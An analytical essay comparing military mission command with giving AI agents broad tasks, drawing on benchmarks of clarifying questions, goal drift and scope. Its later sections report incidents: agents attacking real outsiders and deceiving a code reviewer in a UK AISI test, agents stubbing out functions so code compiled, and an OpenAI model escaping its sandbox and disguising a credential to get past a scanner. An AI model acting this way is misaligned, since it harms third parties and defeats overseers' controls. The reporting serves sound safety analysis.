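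The track is dusty, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 percent, and the vehicle tells the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the only usable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour and reports this to the commander, who receives the message partway through the detour and approves. The soldier reaches the surgeons.

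Hepworth and colleagues see the detour as mission command much as a human subordinate would practise it, and it does follow the American rule for someone who can't reach the commander. But the story tests very little. The commander had already chosen the route and decided how to trade the casualty's time against the safety of the unit. The order required only a report and a recommendation above 5 percent, and the vehicle tried to send them. The machine made one modest choice on its own, with a stable patient. The story was written so that this choice was right, much as the Prussian General Staff picked examples of initiative that had turned out well.

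Suppose the only detour ran through a crowded village, where a military vehicle might draw fire onto the residents, and the commander had said nothing about villages. A medic driving the vehicle would know to hesitate, and it would be useful to learn whether the machine would too.

Kate Devitt, who introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023, meant something more restrictive by it. Hepworth and colleagues describe her proposal as borrowing from medicine, where patients write advance directives about their treatment in case they later can't speak for themselves. An advance control directive would likewise set out the bounded actions that an autonomous system may take in a range of scenarios. People then wouldn't have to intervene constantly, and there would be a human decision on record to examine if something went wrong.

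Shattuck and Woods saw the same weakness in contingency plans, which help only with obstacles that someone foresaw. A directive would have helped in the ambulance story, though, because the commander never told the vehicle what to do if nobody answered. Loss of contact is among the easiest problems to foresee. A commander could give a directive for it in advance and still rely on the stated purpose for surprises like the village.

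### Who answers for an agent

Hepworth and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons leave no gap in accountability, because a chain of human decisions always leads to their use. They place accountability in the military unit as a whole, with its controls, norms and regulations. This is risky because each person in a long chain can blame someone else.

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), an Air Force major, writes that when a commander delegates to a human, the subordinate becomes answerable for how he uses the authority, while the commander remains responsible for the mission. Tasks can pass down the chain to an AI agent in the same way, but the agent can't be held answerable because it has "no career to end" and, in law, no guilty mind. The commander who fielded the agent must therefore answer for what a human subordinate would have, including tasks that agents gave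 to other agents and no human wrote.

Nichols wants agents under a commander so that no human can avoid responsibility by blaming them. He would have units record mission orders, agents' instructions to one another and every human intervention. Units would also count agents according to whose authority they act under and which missions they have qualified for. For now, he would keep agents away from lethal force.

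This agrees with the American rule that the commander alone answers for what subordinates do. But an officer may then have to answer for a failure he had no way to prevent, such as one caused by how a company trained the model. Höhn's model has the opposite risk, that blame falls unfairly on the employee. Nichols proposes that commanders control the models themselves, so that they can examine and retrain them. That would help, but Richard and colleagues note that even the developers can't interpret the inner workings of their most advanced systems, and a battalion's staff probably couldn't either.

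An officer is also responsible for a minefield he orders his troops to lay, though a mine isn't a subordinate, so being responsible for an AI agent's actions doesn't require calling it one. The word is more useful as a reminder of what a commander owes anyone he delegates to: a clear purpose, a backbrief, limits and supervision. But it may also lead people to treat the agent as someone who can share the blame.

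A common objection to commanding an agent is that it can't be punished. Armies punish people to deter them, to correct them, to remove them from a post and to do justice. There is no obvious way to deter an agent, but the Army doesn't want honest subordinates to act out of fear anyway. Removal works well enough. When the king relieved Steinmetz, Moltke benefited from his absence, and Steinmetz's promotion to field marshal the next year did no harm. A commander can withdraw an agent in seconds, but if the replacement runs on the same model, the post goes back to essentially the same subordinate.

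Agents differ most from soldiers in how they are corrected. A commander can rewrite an agent's orders or narrow its scope, but only whoever controls the model can retrain it, which changes every copy. If an outside company controls the model, the commander depends on that company for correction that a colonel would normally give a captain in person. If someone was negligent, any punishment has to fall on people, since only people can deserve it.

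### Filling the gaps in an order

Pigeau and McCann thought people pass on implicit intent mainly by living, training and working together, which an agent hasn't done with its commander. But it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and its developer has trained it further on how to behave. If it were ordered to secure an area for relief workers and asked what the troops must not do, it would probably mention shelling a village to silence one sniper. It is harder for the agent to remember this halfway through a long task, when nobody has asked.

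An agent is more likely to lack local knowledge, such as what this commander objects to and what went wrong last month. A commander could assume that a new agent has basic schooling until events prove otherwise, as the Army does with strangers in a large war, but that schooling probably came from a company with mostly civilian customers in mind. *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence*, an online post from the Australian Army Research Centre, adds that an AI system must explain its own intent to the people and machines around it, fast enough to keep up with their decisions.

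Agents could pick up local knowledge by keeping a memory of earlier missions and corrections. But Richard and colleagues found that memory makes test results outdated, so an agent that learns its commander's ways also becomes less like the system that testers approved. A captain changes with experience too, but his colonel sees him most days and notices. The commander could instead write down the local expectations and give the same page to every new agent. This would keep the agent closer to the tested version, but the page would leave out implicit intent, which consists of what nobody thought to write down.

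### Refusing an unlawful order

According to a U.S. Army summary of a 2024 thesis, Dash Dalrymple warned that delegating decisions to AI could remove an ethical check, since human subordinates can refuse an unethical order. Dalrymple recommended giving AI systems conservative ethical rules and training their operators in ethics.

The human check is valuable but far from reliable. The two soldiers at Iron Triangle shot the prisoners when they should have refused, and claimed that their superiors had ordered the killings. Developers train AI models to refuse some requests, so an agent may sometimes do better than those soldiers. But it may also refuse lawful orders that resemble forbidden ones, and an army can't plan around such refusals.

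American policy discourages companies from deciding what their models will do for the armed forces. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that American troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The memorandum, which Nguyen and Horowitz discuss in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict the government's use. Many observers connect that provision to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

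The memorandum requires AI systems to operate within the law and to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape their internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. An agent could meet both requirements and refuse unlawful orders. But whoever can steer it can presumably stop it from refusing, whereas a soldier's duty to refuse doesn't depend on his commander's permission.

Software limits of the kind Richard and colleagues discuss can replace part of the check. A program can prevent an agent from attacking outside a marked area, but it is much harder to write a rule for recognising that a man inside the area has put his hands up.

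A commander who wants a company to do something criminal needs many people to go along with it, and any of them may refuse or report it. With a hundred AI agents instead, he might need no other people, and if the agents all run on the same model, they will probably all refuse or all obey.

### A hundred copies of one subordinate

As Nichols puts it, one soldier's bad day doesn't affect a thousand others. A flaw in one AI agent, however, may exist in every agent with the same weights, the learned numbers that produce a model's behaviour.

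A calculation shows how much this costs. Go back to the battalion at the river, and suppose that 100 subordinates each estimate the best time to cross. Each estimate has an error variance of 4, which makes it typically about two hours off, and the commander uses the average. The variance of an average of 100 errors is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by 100 squared. There are 100 variances, each equal to σ², and 9,900 covariances, each equal to ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between any two subordinates' errors. So

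variance of the average = (100σ² + 9,900ρσ²) / 10,000 = σ² × (0.01 + 0.99ρ)

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Variance of the average, as a share of one subordinate's | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 12 minutes |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 40 minutes |
| 0.3 | 30.7% | 1 hour 6 minutes |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | 1 hour 54 minutes |

A hundred opinions are far better than one if their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.9, they improve on a single opinion by about six minutes. Adding copies doesn't help, because even a million would leave the variance at 90 percent of a single opinion's.

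The 0.9 is an assumption, and the true figure will depend on the kind of mistake. Two runs of the same model may make different careless slips, but they will tend to misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way. Human subordinates aren't independent either. The German generals of 1914 had learned from the same manual and shared its blind spot about initiative. For humans, 0.3 is probably a fairer figure than 0, but copies still do much worse.

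An average error rate also doesn't show whether subordinates fail together. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of misreading an order. Over many operations, an average of five in every hundred will misread it, whether or not their errors are related. If the errors are independent, there will nearly always be a few who misread the order, and the rest of the force can cover for them. If they all make the same error together, the whole force reads the order correctly 95 percent of the time and misreads it the other 5 percent. A commander could see a dozen operations go perfectly and not know that the whole force could fail at once.

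Shared errors weaken checking too. Averaging the estimates of two independent officers halves the variance, but averaging those of two copies of a model whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by only 5 percent. A second copy is therefore a poor check on the first one's plan, and a person or a different model is likely to catch more. The June memorandum directs agencies to buy AI from several suppliers, mainly to avoid depending on one. That should also reduce the correlation, although models trained on much the same text will still share some mistakes.

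Copies have an advantage when units must act together. In the earlier example, two officers who misread the river independently had an average squared gap of 8 between their crossing times. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average falls to 0.8. Nichols mentions another advantage, that whoever finds a flaw in a model they control can correct it in all the copies. But someone has to find the flaw first, preferably in an operation whose failure the force could withstand.

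### Stopping to ask

The Pentagon gives autonomous weapons much less freedom than the Army gives lieutenants. Its Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Testing must show that the weapon will complete an attack within a time, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must break off the attack or get further input from the operator.

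Those intentions are narrower than a commander's intent because they concern the limits of an attack, not the purpose of the operation. When something unexpected happens, a weapon that can't keep to its limits has to stop or ask, whereas a soldier in doubt should act if he can stay within the intent. The difference makes sense if a mistaken attack kills the wrong people and a missed one only loses an opportunity. It makes less sense for defending a ship against incoming missiles, where, according to Viher, the threat is unambiguous and speed justifies full autonomy.

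The directive doesn't cover cyber operations or systems that aren't weapons, so it wouldn't apply to the imaginary ambulance or to most AI agents. Even for weapons, people disagree about what it covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions but keeping their basic approach.

In the June memorandum, Trump gave the Secretary of War (the defense secretary) 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The new version is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". Nichols argues that respect requires the ability to disobey, which subordinates have and tools lack. This reads a lot into one word. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals and keeps commanders and agency heads accountable, so an agent is subject to the chain but not part of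 it.

The 90 days ended in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. Other parts of the department have moved ahead. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the military approved new targeting doctrine in April that anticipates AI starting actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June, uses AI agents to scan military data and offer commanders options, so for now those agents resemble staff officers more than subordinates.

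On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to supply autonomous systems to the whole military (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Two months later, officials set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the directive hasn't changed by then, the new command will be buying weapons that have to stop or ask when they can't stay within their limits.

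## Tests of AI agents given goals and incomplete instructions

An agent must notice that its instructions are incomplete before it can ask about what is missing. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether agents notice this in ordinary work such as fixing software or finding information, usually by deleting part of a complete instruction and comparing the results with and without it. Others have measured whether agents keep to a goal for hours, and whether they stay within their scope when the goal is hard to reach. Like Shattuck, most of these researchers know what the person who wrote the instructions wanted before anyone acts on them.

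### Guessing what the author left out

Companies that build products on language models give the models standing instructions, called prompts, but can't foresee every case. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt omits. The study used three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products), with 20 plausible requirements for each, such as reminding travellers about visas. In the main experiment, each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, and automated checks scored the output on all 20.

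In 41.1 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The models did well with formatting (70.7 percent) and badly with requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9 percent), such as warning about the weather. Much of a commander's implicit intent is also conditional, such as the rule against shelling a village to silence one sniper.

The guesses were also unstable. Success on unstated requirements varied from prompt to prompt more than twice as much as success on stated ones. One update to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made it 48 percent less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A commander who relies on behavior the instructions don't specify may lose it when the supplier updates the model.

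Stating every requirement also led to failures. Models followed a single stated requirement 98.7 percent of the time, but with 19 requirements in the prompt, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0 percent, and that of Llama 3.3, a smaller model from Meta, to 79.7 percent. Yang and colleagues then used a search program to choose which requirements to state. It cut the prompts by more than 40 percent, and compliance with the whole list rose slightly. This fits the Army's rule that a mission order omits whatever everyone can be expected to know, except that the prompt's author has to test what the agent knows. Developers seem to be poor at guessing this, since the models met 65.2 percent of the requirements in developers' own prompts without being told to. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists.

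In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 sessions in which people worked with coding agents. In 56 percent of them, the opening instruction lacked requirements that later proved necessary, and the agent could have inferred about half of the useful additions from the project itself. They then gave software and research tasks to eight leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with either a full specification or a partial instruction. Success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction. A gap remained even when agents had four submissions with feedback on the consequences of each, or when software made them plan before acting. An agent's plan presumably omits whatever the agent has failed to understand. A backbrief can expose such omissions because the commander hears it, though Shattuck's officers still went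 wrong after briefing their commanders.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) partly tests the parts of an order separately. It took tasks with complete instructions and deleted one or two pieces of information. The missing information could be part of the goal (what to deliver), the constraints (thresholds, limits and exclusions), the inputs (which file or system to use) or the context (what a phrase or name refers to). The table gives results for two models on 100 tasks that require calling outside software tools. An agent succeeds if it completes the task at least once in three attempts.

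| Information deleted | Claude Opus 4.5, no questions | Claude Opus 4.5, able to ask | GPT-5.2, no questions | GPT-5.2, able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 42% | 73% | 48% | 71% |
| Constraint | 37% | 78% | 33% | 78% |
| Input | 41% | 84% | 35% | 76% |
| Context | 92% | 92% | 75% | 83% |

Both models had a success rate of 100 percent with full instructions, but the size of the drop means little because Pu and colleagues had picked tasks that the models could do, and half of the shortened versions were ones on which agents had failed every time. The differences between the rows are more informative. Agents filled in missing context well, although that row rests on only about a dozen tasks. They did worse without a constraint than without a goal, but this order reversed on a second group of tasks in a simulated company, so the ranking may depend on the work.

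Most of these constraints are details of the job, such as what makes a customer a "top" customer. *AM-Bench* (2026) also covers limits on what an agent may do. Unclear goals mainly stopped agents from finishing, while unclear constraints made them break the rules more often, and few agents asked for clarification first. *AM-Bench* advises users to say, for example, whether permission to read a report extends to its underlying records, but nobody has tested how much that advice helps.

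A vague detail can do more damage than a missing one. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase like "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, but when the detail was left out entirely, they sometimes asked for it. Some of the officers in Shattuck's study had the same trouble with "delay", which each side thought it understood.

### Asking in time

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 reports of real software faults, using a model to remove much of the detail from each report. Agents tried to fix each fault with the full report, with the short one, or with the short one and a simulated user who had the full version. When required to ask the simulated user questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its success rate with the full report, and Llama 3.1 reached 54 percent.

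When agents could choose whether to ask questions, they often didn't. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44 percent of the shortened reports. When told that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask about 18 percent and asked needlessly about 3 percent of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder, a strong model from Alibaba, never asked under any wording of the prompt. The shortened reports left out more information than vague reports from real users usually do, so the gaps should have been easy to notice.

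Agents that investigated first asked the most efficient questions, as a commander would want a platoon leader to do. When they had to ask, the Claude Sonnet models read the code and then asked roughly four questions about things the code couldn't show. Qwen 3 Coder started asking immediately. It asked six questions, some about details it could have found itself, and learned only slightly more.

Later models haven't clearly fixed this. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (April 2026), leading models passed 75 to 89 percent of tasks when they had complete information, but 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users with different habits. On tasks that involved finding information, where users left out the most, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0 percent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8 percent)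 asked a question in more than 5 percent of cases. Across all the models, 24 percent of questions were about something the user had left out, 53 percent were about something the user had already said, and the rest had nothing to do with the requirements.

How often agents ask questions depends on their instructions. On tasks that required an action, the agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked in 78 percent of cases when the user wanted to review first, and in 16 percent when the user told them to act. Pu and colleagues varied one line in the instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 300 runs, it asked 266 questions when the line described a user sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when the line described a busy executive. On a measure that gives partial credit, the benefit from asking fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. The number of questions fell by about half but the benefit fell by only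 about a third, so the agent was dropping the less useful questions first.

Training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask. *HiL-Bench* scores both what share of an agent's questions were worth asking and what share of the gaps in its instructions it asked about, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. *HiL-Bench* also reports that a fairly small model trained on a reward based on that score became better at asking and at the tasks, including tasks of a kind it hadn't practised. *CLEAT* (2026) describes another trained agent, tested on single instructions rather than tasks lasting hours. It asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of the vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84 percent of all cases, vague and complete.

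A good question can still come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld part of an instruction and then supplied it at a chosen point in the run. They reasoned that work already done on a wrong guess can't be recovered, so

value of an answer at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

where *C*(*t*) is the share of the work that the agent has already committed to its guess. If an answer at the start would raise the success rate by 40 points, and the agent has committed a quarter of the work, the answer can now add at most 30.

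On tasks with outside software tools, agents that knew the goal from the beginning succeeded 80 percent of the time, again counting the best of three attempts, and agents that never learned it succeeded 40 percent of the time. Agents given the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded 78 percent of the time, and those given it three tenths of the way through succeeded 50 percent of the time. By seven tenths, giving them the goal no longer helped. Telling agents which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through.

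The evidence for the steep drop comes from only 18 combinations of task and model. In software repair, agents that learned the goal nine tenths of the way through still succeeded 71 percent of the time, against 46 percent for those that never learned it. Gulati and colleagues' software results contradict the claim in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none.

They also recorded when agents asked questions without being prompted. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, and its first question came on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 sessions, halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An army holds the backbrief before the action, when a misunderstanding about the goal is easiest to correct. This is consistent with the finding that agents ask better questions after looking around, because an agent can read files without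 committing to anything, as long as it asks before building on a guess.

In these tests, models play the users who answer the agent's questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave their simulated user the full report, and it answered only from that. They concede that it may be more cooperative than a real user. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78 percent of the simulated users' answers added details that the task didn't contain, and 9 percent contradicted the task. In one case the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024. Real users also misremember what they want, though nobody has shown that they do it at this rate.

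### Keeping to the goal over a long task

Grant's letter was useful to Sherman for months, but an agent that understands its goal at the start might stray from it within a few hours. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) defines goal drift as a tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline when the environment offers competing goals, or after the agent has pursued some other goal as a means to an end. All the agents tested drifted more in long tasks that required adaptation and under pressure from the environment. One cause seemed to be that agents increasingly repeated patterns as the record of their actions grew.

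*Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026) tested newer models in a simulated hedge fund with orders to maximize profit, and they mostly kept to that goal under the same kind of pressure. But when they were given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it. An officer who takes over mid-battle can make the same mistake by reading the log and continuing whatever his predecessor was doing. A company that hands a half-finished task from one agent to another may need to pass on the original purpose as well as the record.

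The longest runs with good results come from *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a November test in which agents planned and built browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls. The test measured how much of an agent's work served the goal of building the assigned game, and how much followed the plan the agent made before coding. Over full runs, 96 to 100 percent of the work served the goal. On large tasks, all of GPT-6.1 Sol's work served the goal, but the share that followed its original plan fell from 100 to 91.4 percent in the last quarter of the run.

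Most of the work outside the agent's plan was on features approved after the agent wrote the plan. The agent kept to the purpose, but this was closer to an officer carrying out an amended order than to disciplined initiative. The game builders also had no competing goal, so the test provides little evidence about drift under pressure.

An agent's average result can hide its worst runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to how full the agent's working memory was.

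*The Horizon Gap* names memory as one cause of drift. When the record of a long task grows too large, software compresses it, which can erase information without warning. The game builders went through several compressions without forgetting the game, but a half-built game is a reminder of the goal. A prohibition leaves no such reminder, so if the office manager's agent loses the line about not opening calendar entries, nothing in the booking system will bring it back.

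Testers also have no agreed way to tell drift from good judgment, although several groups have proposed measures. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent may reorder its priorities because of new intelligence, which a commander would want, or because it has misread the intent, and that no accepted criterion separates the two. Sonnenberger made the same complaint about how armies judge officers who depart from orders.

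### Staying within scope

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had AI agents attack two simulated computer networks to compare the networks. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 attempts. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

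Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-scope actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 percent). These rates are uncertain because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

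OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but included no rules for using the internet. AISI had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools. It had been unsure whether models with safety training needed to be told not to attack outsiders. In mission command terms, AISI relied on implicit intent. A human tester would have known that the exercise was meant to measure skill against a simulated network, and that tricking a stranger would harm the stranger and spoil the measurement.

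Some of the prompts were also faulty and led the agent to believe wrongly that it couldn't succeed within its scope. Steinmetz and Kluck had no such excuse, and neither did some of the agents, which went outside their scope even when they had what they needed to succeed as AISI intended. Better instructions would probably have prevented some of this, but not all. AISI plans tighter controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an action while the agent is working. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described the episode as the institute accidentally attacking other companies. That description places responsibility on whoever gave the order, as the American rule does.

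On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in a later, simulated test. The attacks were of the same kind as the most serious one attempted in July, which was meant to plant harmful code in software that other people use.

OpenAI's own tests were more encouraging. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Part of the evidence is a simulation based on tasks from OpenAI staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports that the simulation produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol.

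The two findings are compatible because, as Socket points out, a model can behave better in the settings OpenAI tested and still not reliably stay within its scope everywhere. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. In one flagged case, Astra changed a script to get around a safeguard, and in another it used a credential it had extracted to read workplace messages.

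OpenAI's figure is the better guide for most users, although the company was testing its own product. It works out to about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks. A person who gives an agent ten tasks a day would see one about every five months on average, and a company that runs 1,000 a day would see four or five a week. AISI's July rates aren't forecasts for either, because the institute chose permissive settings to find out the most the models could do. It can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it was unsure when the agents understood that their targets were real.

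These tests may still be relevant to broad mandates. Ordinary users rarely give an agent a goal it can reach only by breaking the rules, but some will do so unknowingly, as the office manager might if every large room is taken.

Richard and colleagues report that in published tests that pressured agents to get results, many leading models broke their constraints, and newer generations weren't reliably safer. Switching to a newer model may therefore not help.

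### Testing purpose against steps

Pu and colleagues delete pieces from instructions that already mix desired results with methods, whereas a commander chooses between a mission order and a detailed one. An agent could do badly when its instructions have gaps and still do better when given a purpose than when given a list of steps.

A direct test would have the same person write two orders for one task, one giving the purpose and the other the steps. Both orders would need the same limits, because different limits might affect how often agents went outside their scope. Several people would have to write orders, because with only a few authors a good result might reflect one clear writer. A third order giving both purpose and steps would be worth adding, since many real instructions give both.

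Half of the runs would go as the author expected. In the other half, something would break the plan, as in Shattuck's exercise: a step would become impossible, or the agent would finish early with useful work left to do. The author would write down beforehand what he or she wanted in each case. If the argument for mission command holds for agents, the detailed order should do about as well or better in the undisturbed runs, and the mission order should do better only when the plan breaks. If the mission order did better in both halves, that would suggest the author had written poor steps.

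The main measure would be how often the agent's choice matched what the person who wrote the instructions wanted. Testers would also have to read the agent's record, because three of Shattuck's officers did the right thing only after misreading the situation. Testers would count actions outside the scope, and they would score questions separately, because an agent that asked about every surprise might always make the right choice without saving anyone any work. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test of software built from incomplete requirements, already scores an agent's questions separately from its finished program.

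Such a test needs many runs. Suppose agents match the author 50 percent of the time with one order and 60 percent with the other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, testers would need about 385 disturbed runs of each kind, and more if many runs shared a task or an author. Shattuck's study had 32 decisions in all. Serious misbehaviour is much rarer, so telling a rate of one in 1,600 from one in 800 would take about 38,000 runs of each kind, fewer than OpenAI used in its simulation.

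## What AI agents have done with broad tasks in real use

Until someone runs that comparison, evidence about broad tasks outside the laboratory comes mostly from people who gave agents large jobs and wrote about the results. Four accounts from July and August 2026 are detailed enough to compare with the military cases. In the first, agents rewrote a large program that people now use every day. In the other three, agents went past limits that their developers had set, or thought they had set. Those three began as evaluations inside AI companies, but the agents' actions affected real outsiders.

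### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to release the computer's memory themselves. Forgetting to do so, or doing it twice, had repeatedly caused leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. In May 2026 Sumner used AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He isn't neutral, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and the agents ran on a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5.

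Before having Claude rewrite Bun from Zig to Rust, Sumner spent about three hours discussing how each common Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers up as a guide. Agents then traced when the program should release each piece of memory, other agents checked their conclusions, and Sumner read over both documents. He wanted a literal translation, with improvements left for later. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. Willison (2026) called the result extremely sophisticated engineering and mentioned the trial runs in particular.

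The end state was also more precise than most commanders can make theirs. The new program had to do whatever the old one did, and Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on either version.

Even so, the agents misread some instructions. Two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began undoing each other's work, and Sumner had to ban the commands responsible. Later he told them to make every part of the program compile, meaning the Rust compiler would accept it. Some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. He had not stated the purpose because it seemed obvious. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. The agents had misread his intent, much as Bülow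 and Kluck had different ideas of the battle in 1914, but Sumner was reading the output and caught the problem the same day or soon after.

Sumner couldn't read the whole change, which added just over a million lines. He compared a good deal of the old and new code side by side and relied on other checks for the rest. Two agents reviewed each piece of work. They were copies of the model that wrote it, but they couldn't see the writer's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong. This helps counter a model's bias toward its own work, though copies of the same model may still miss the same errors. The test suite was a more independent check because it existed before the port. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any.

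At least 19 faults still got through, all since fixed. In one, an agent had set a temporary limit on how many long file names Bun could store, with a note that a later phase would supply the real value. Nobody supplied it, so the limit stayed at about 270,000 names, down from 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded it.

The port used about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's list prices, and by July the new version had fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the new version since June. Willison found evidence for this in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained the version number of a Bun release that was not yet out.

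Sumner commanded the port much as an army commands a breach, closely controlling the method wherever 64 agents might get in each other's way and leaving them to work out individual fixes. The port is good evidence that agents can do a very large job under close supervision, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if given little more than a purpose. Some of Bun's own tests could use up the machine's resources, so Sumner wrote that he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system enforce limits on memory and processing, though the machine still crashed several times.

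### Results meant only for Slack

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In an internal evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's own instructions ask entrants to submit through GitHub.

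The model found a real improvement in the training method and then followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, blocked outside access, so it spent about an hour finding a weakness, got out, and submitted its result publicly. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

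The agent had two conflicting instructions, and the word "only" should have settled which one counted. Kluck also chose the reading of his orders that gave him more freedom, but he didn't have to break through a barrier that his own side had built. That makes the agent's conduct look more like Steinmetz's defiance. But the agent may simply have forgotten the instruction. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training improved this. It doesn't say whether forgetting played a part in the GitHub submission. A reminder might have prevented the submission if the agent had forgotten the instruction, but would have done little if the agent remembered it and gave more weight to the contest's rules.

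In a second episode, the model tried to recover other systems' private answers to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a security scanner detected a credential and stopped it, the model disguised the credential and tried again. Unlike Steinmetz, who concealed his headquarters, the model reported its misconduct as it went along in its comments to the user, though such reports help only if someone reads them in time.

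OpenAI paused internal use of the model and concluded that approving actions one at a time wasn't enough, since each step can look harmless even when the whole sequence does something nobody would approve. It built a monitor that reviews the whole run, pauses the session if the agent seems to be getting round a limit, and asks the user to look. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier episodes with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be of low severity. One was a command that would have shut down every process the agent had permission to shut down on that machine, but it timed out before it ran, which is presumably part of why it was rated low.

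OpenAI then restored limited access and, by 20 July, had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks. Its response matched Army doctrine, which advises commanders to narrow a subordinate's freedom after a failure and then widen it again under closer supervision. But on the day OpenAI published this account, its investigators connected the attack on Hugging Face to another group of its agents, in evaluations that the company's monitors didn't cover.

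### An order that misdescribed the situation

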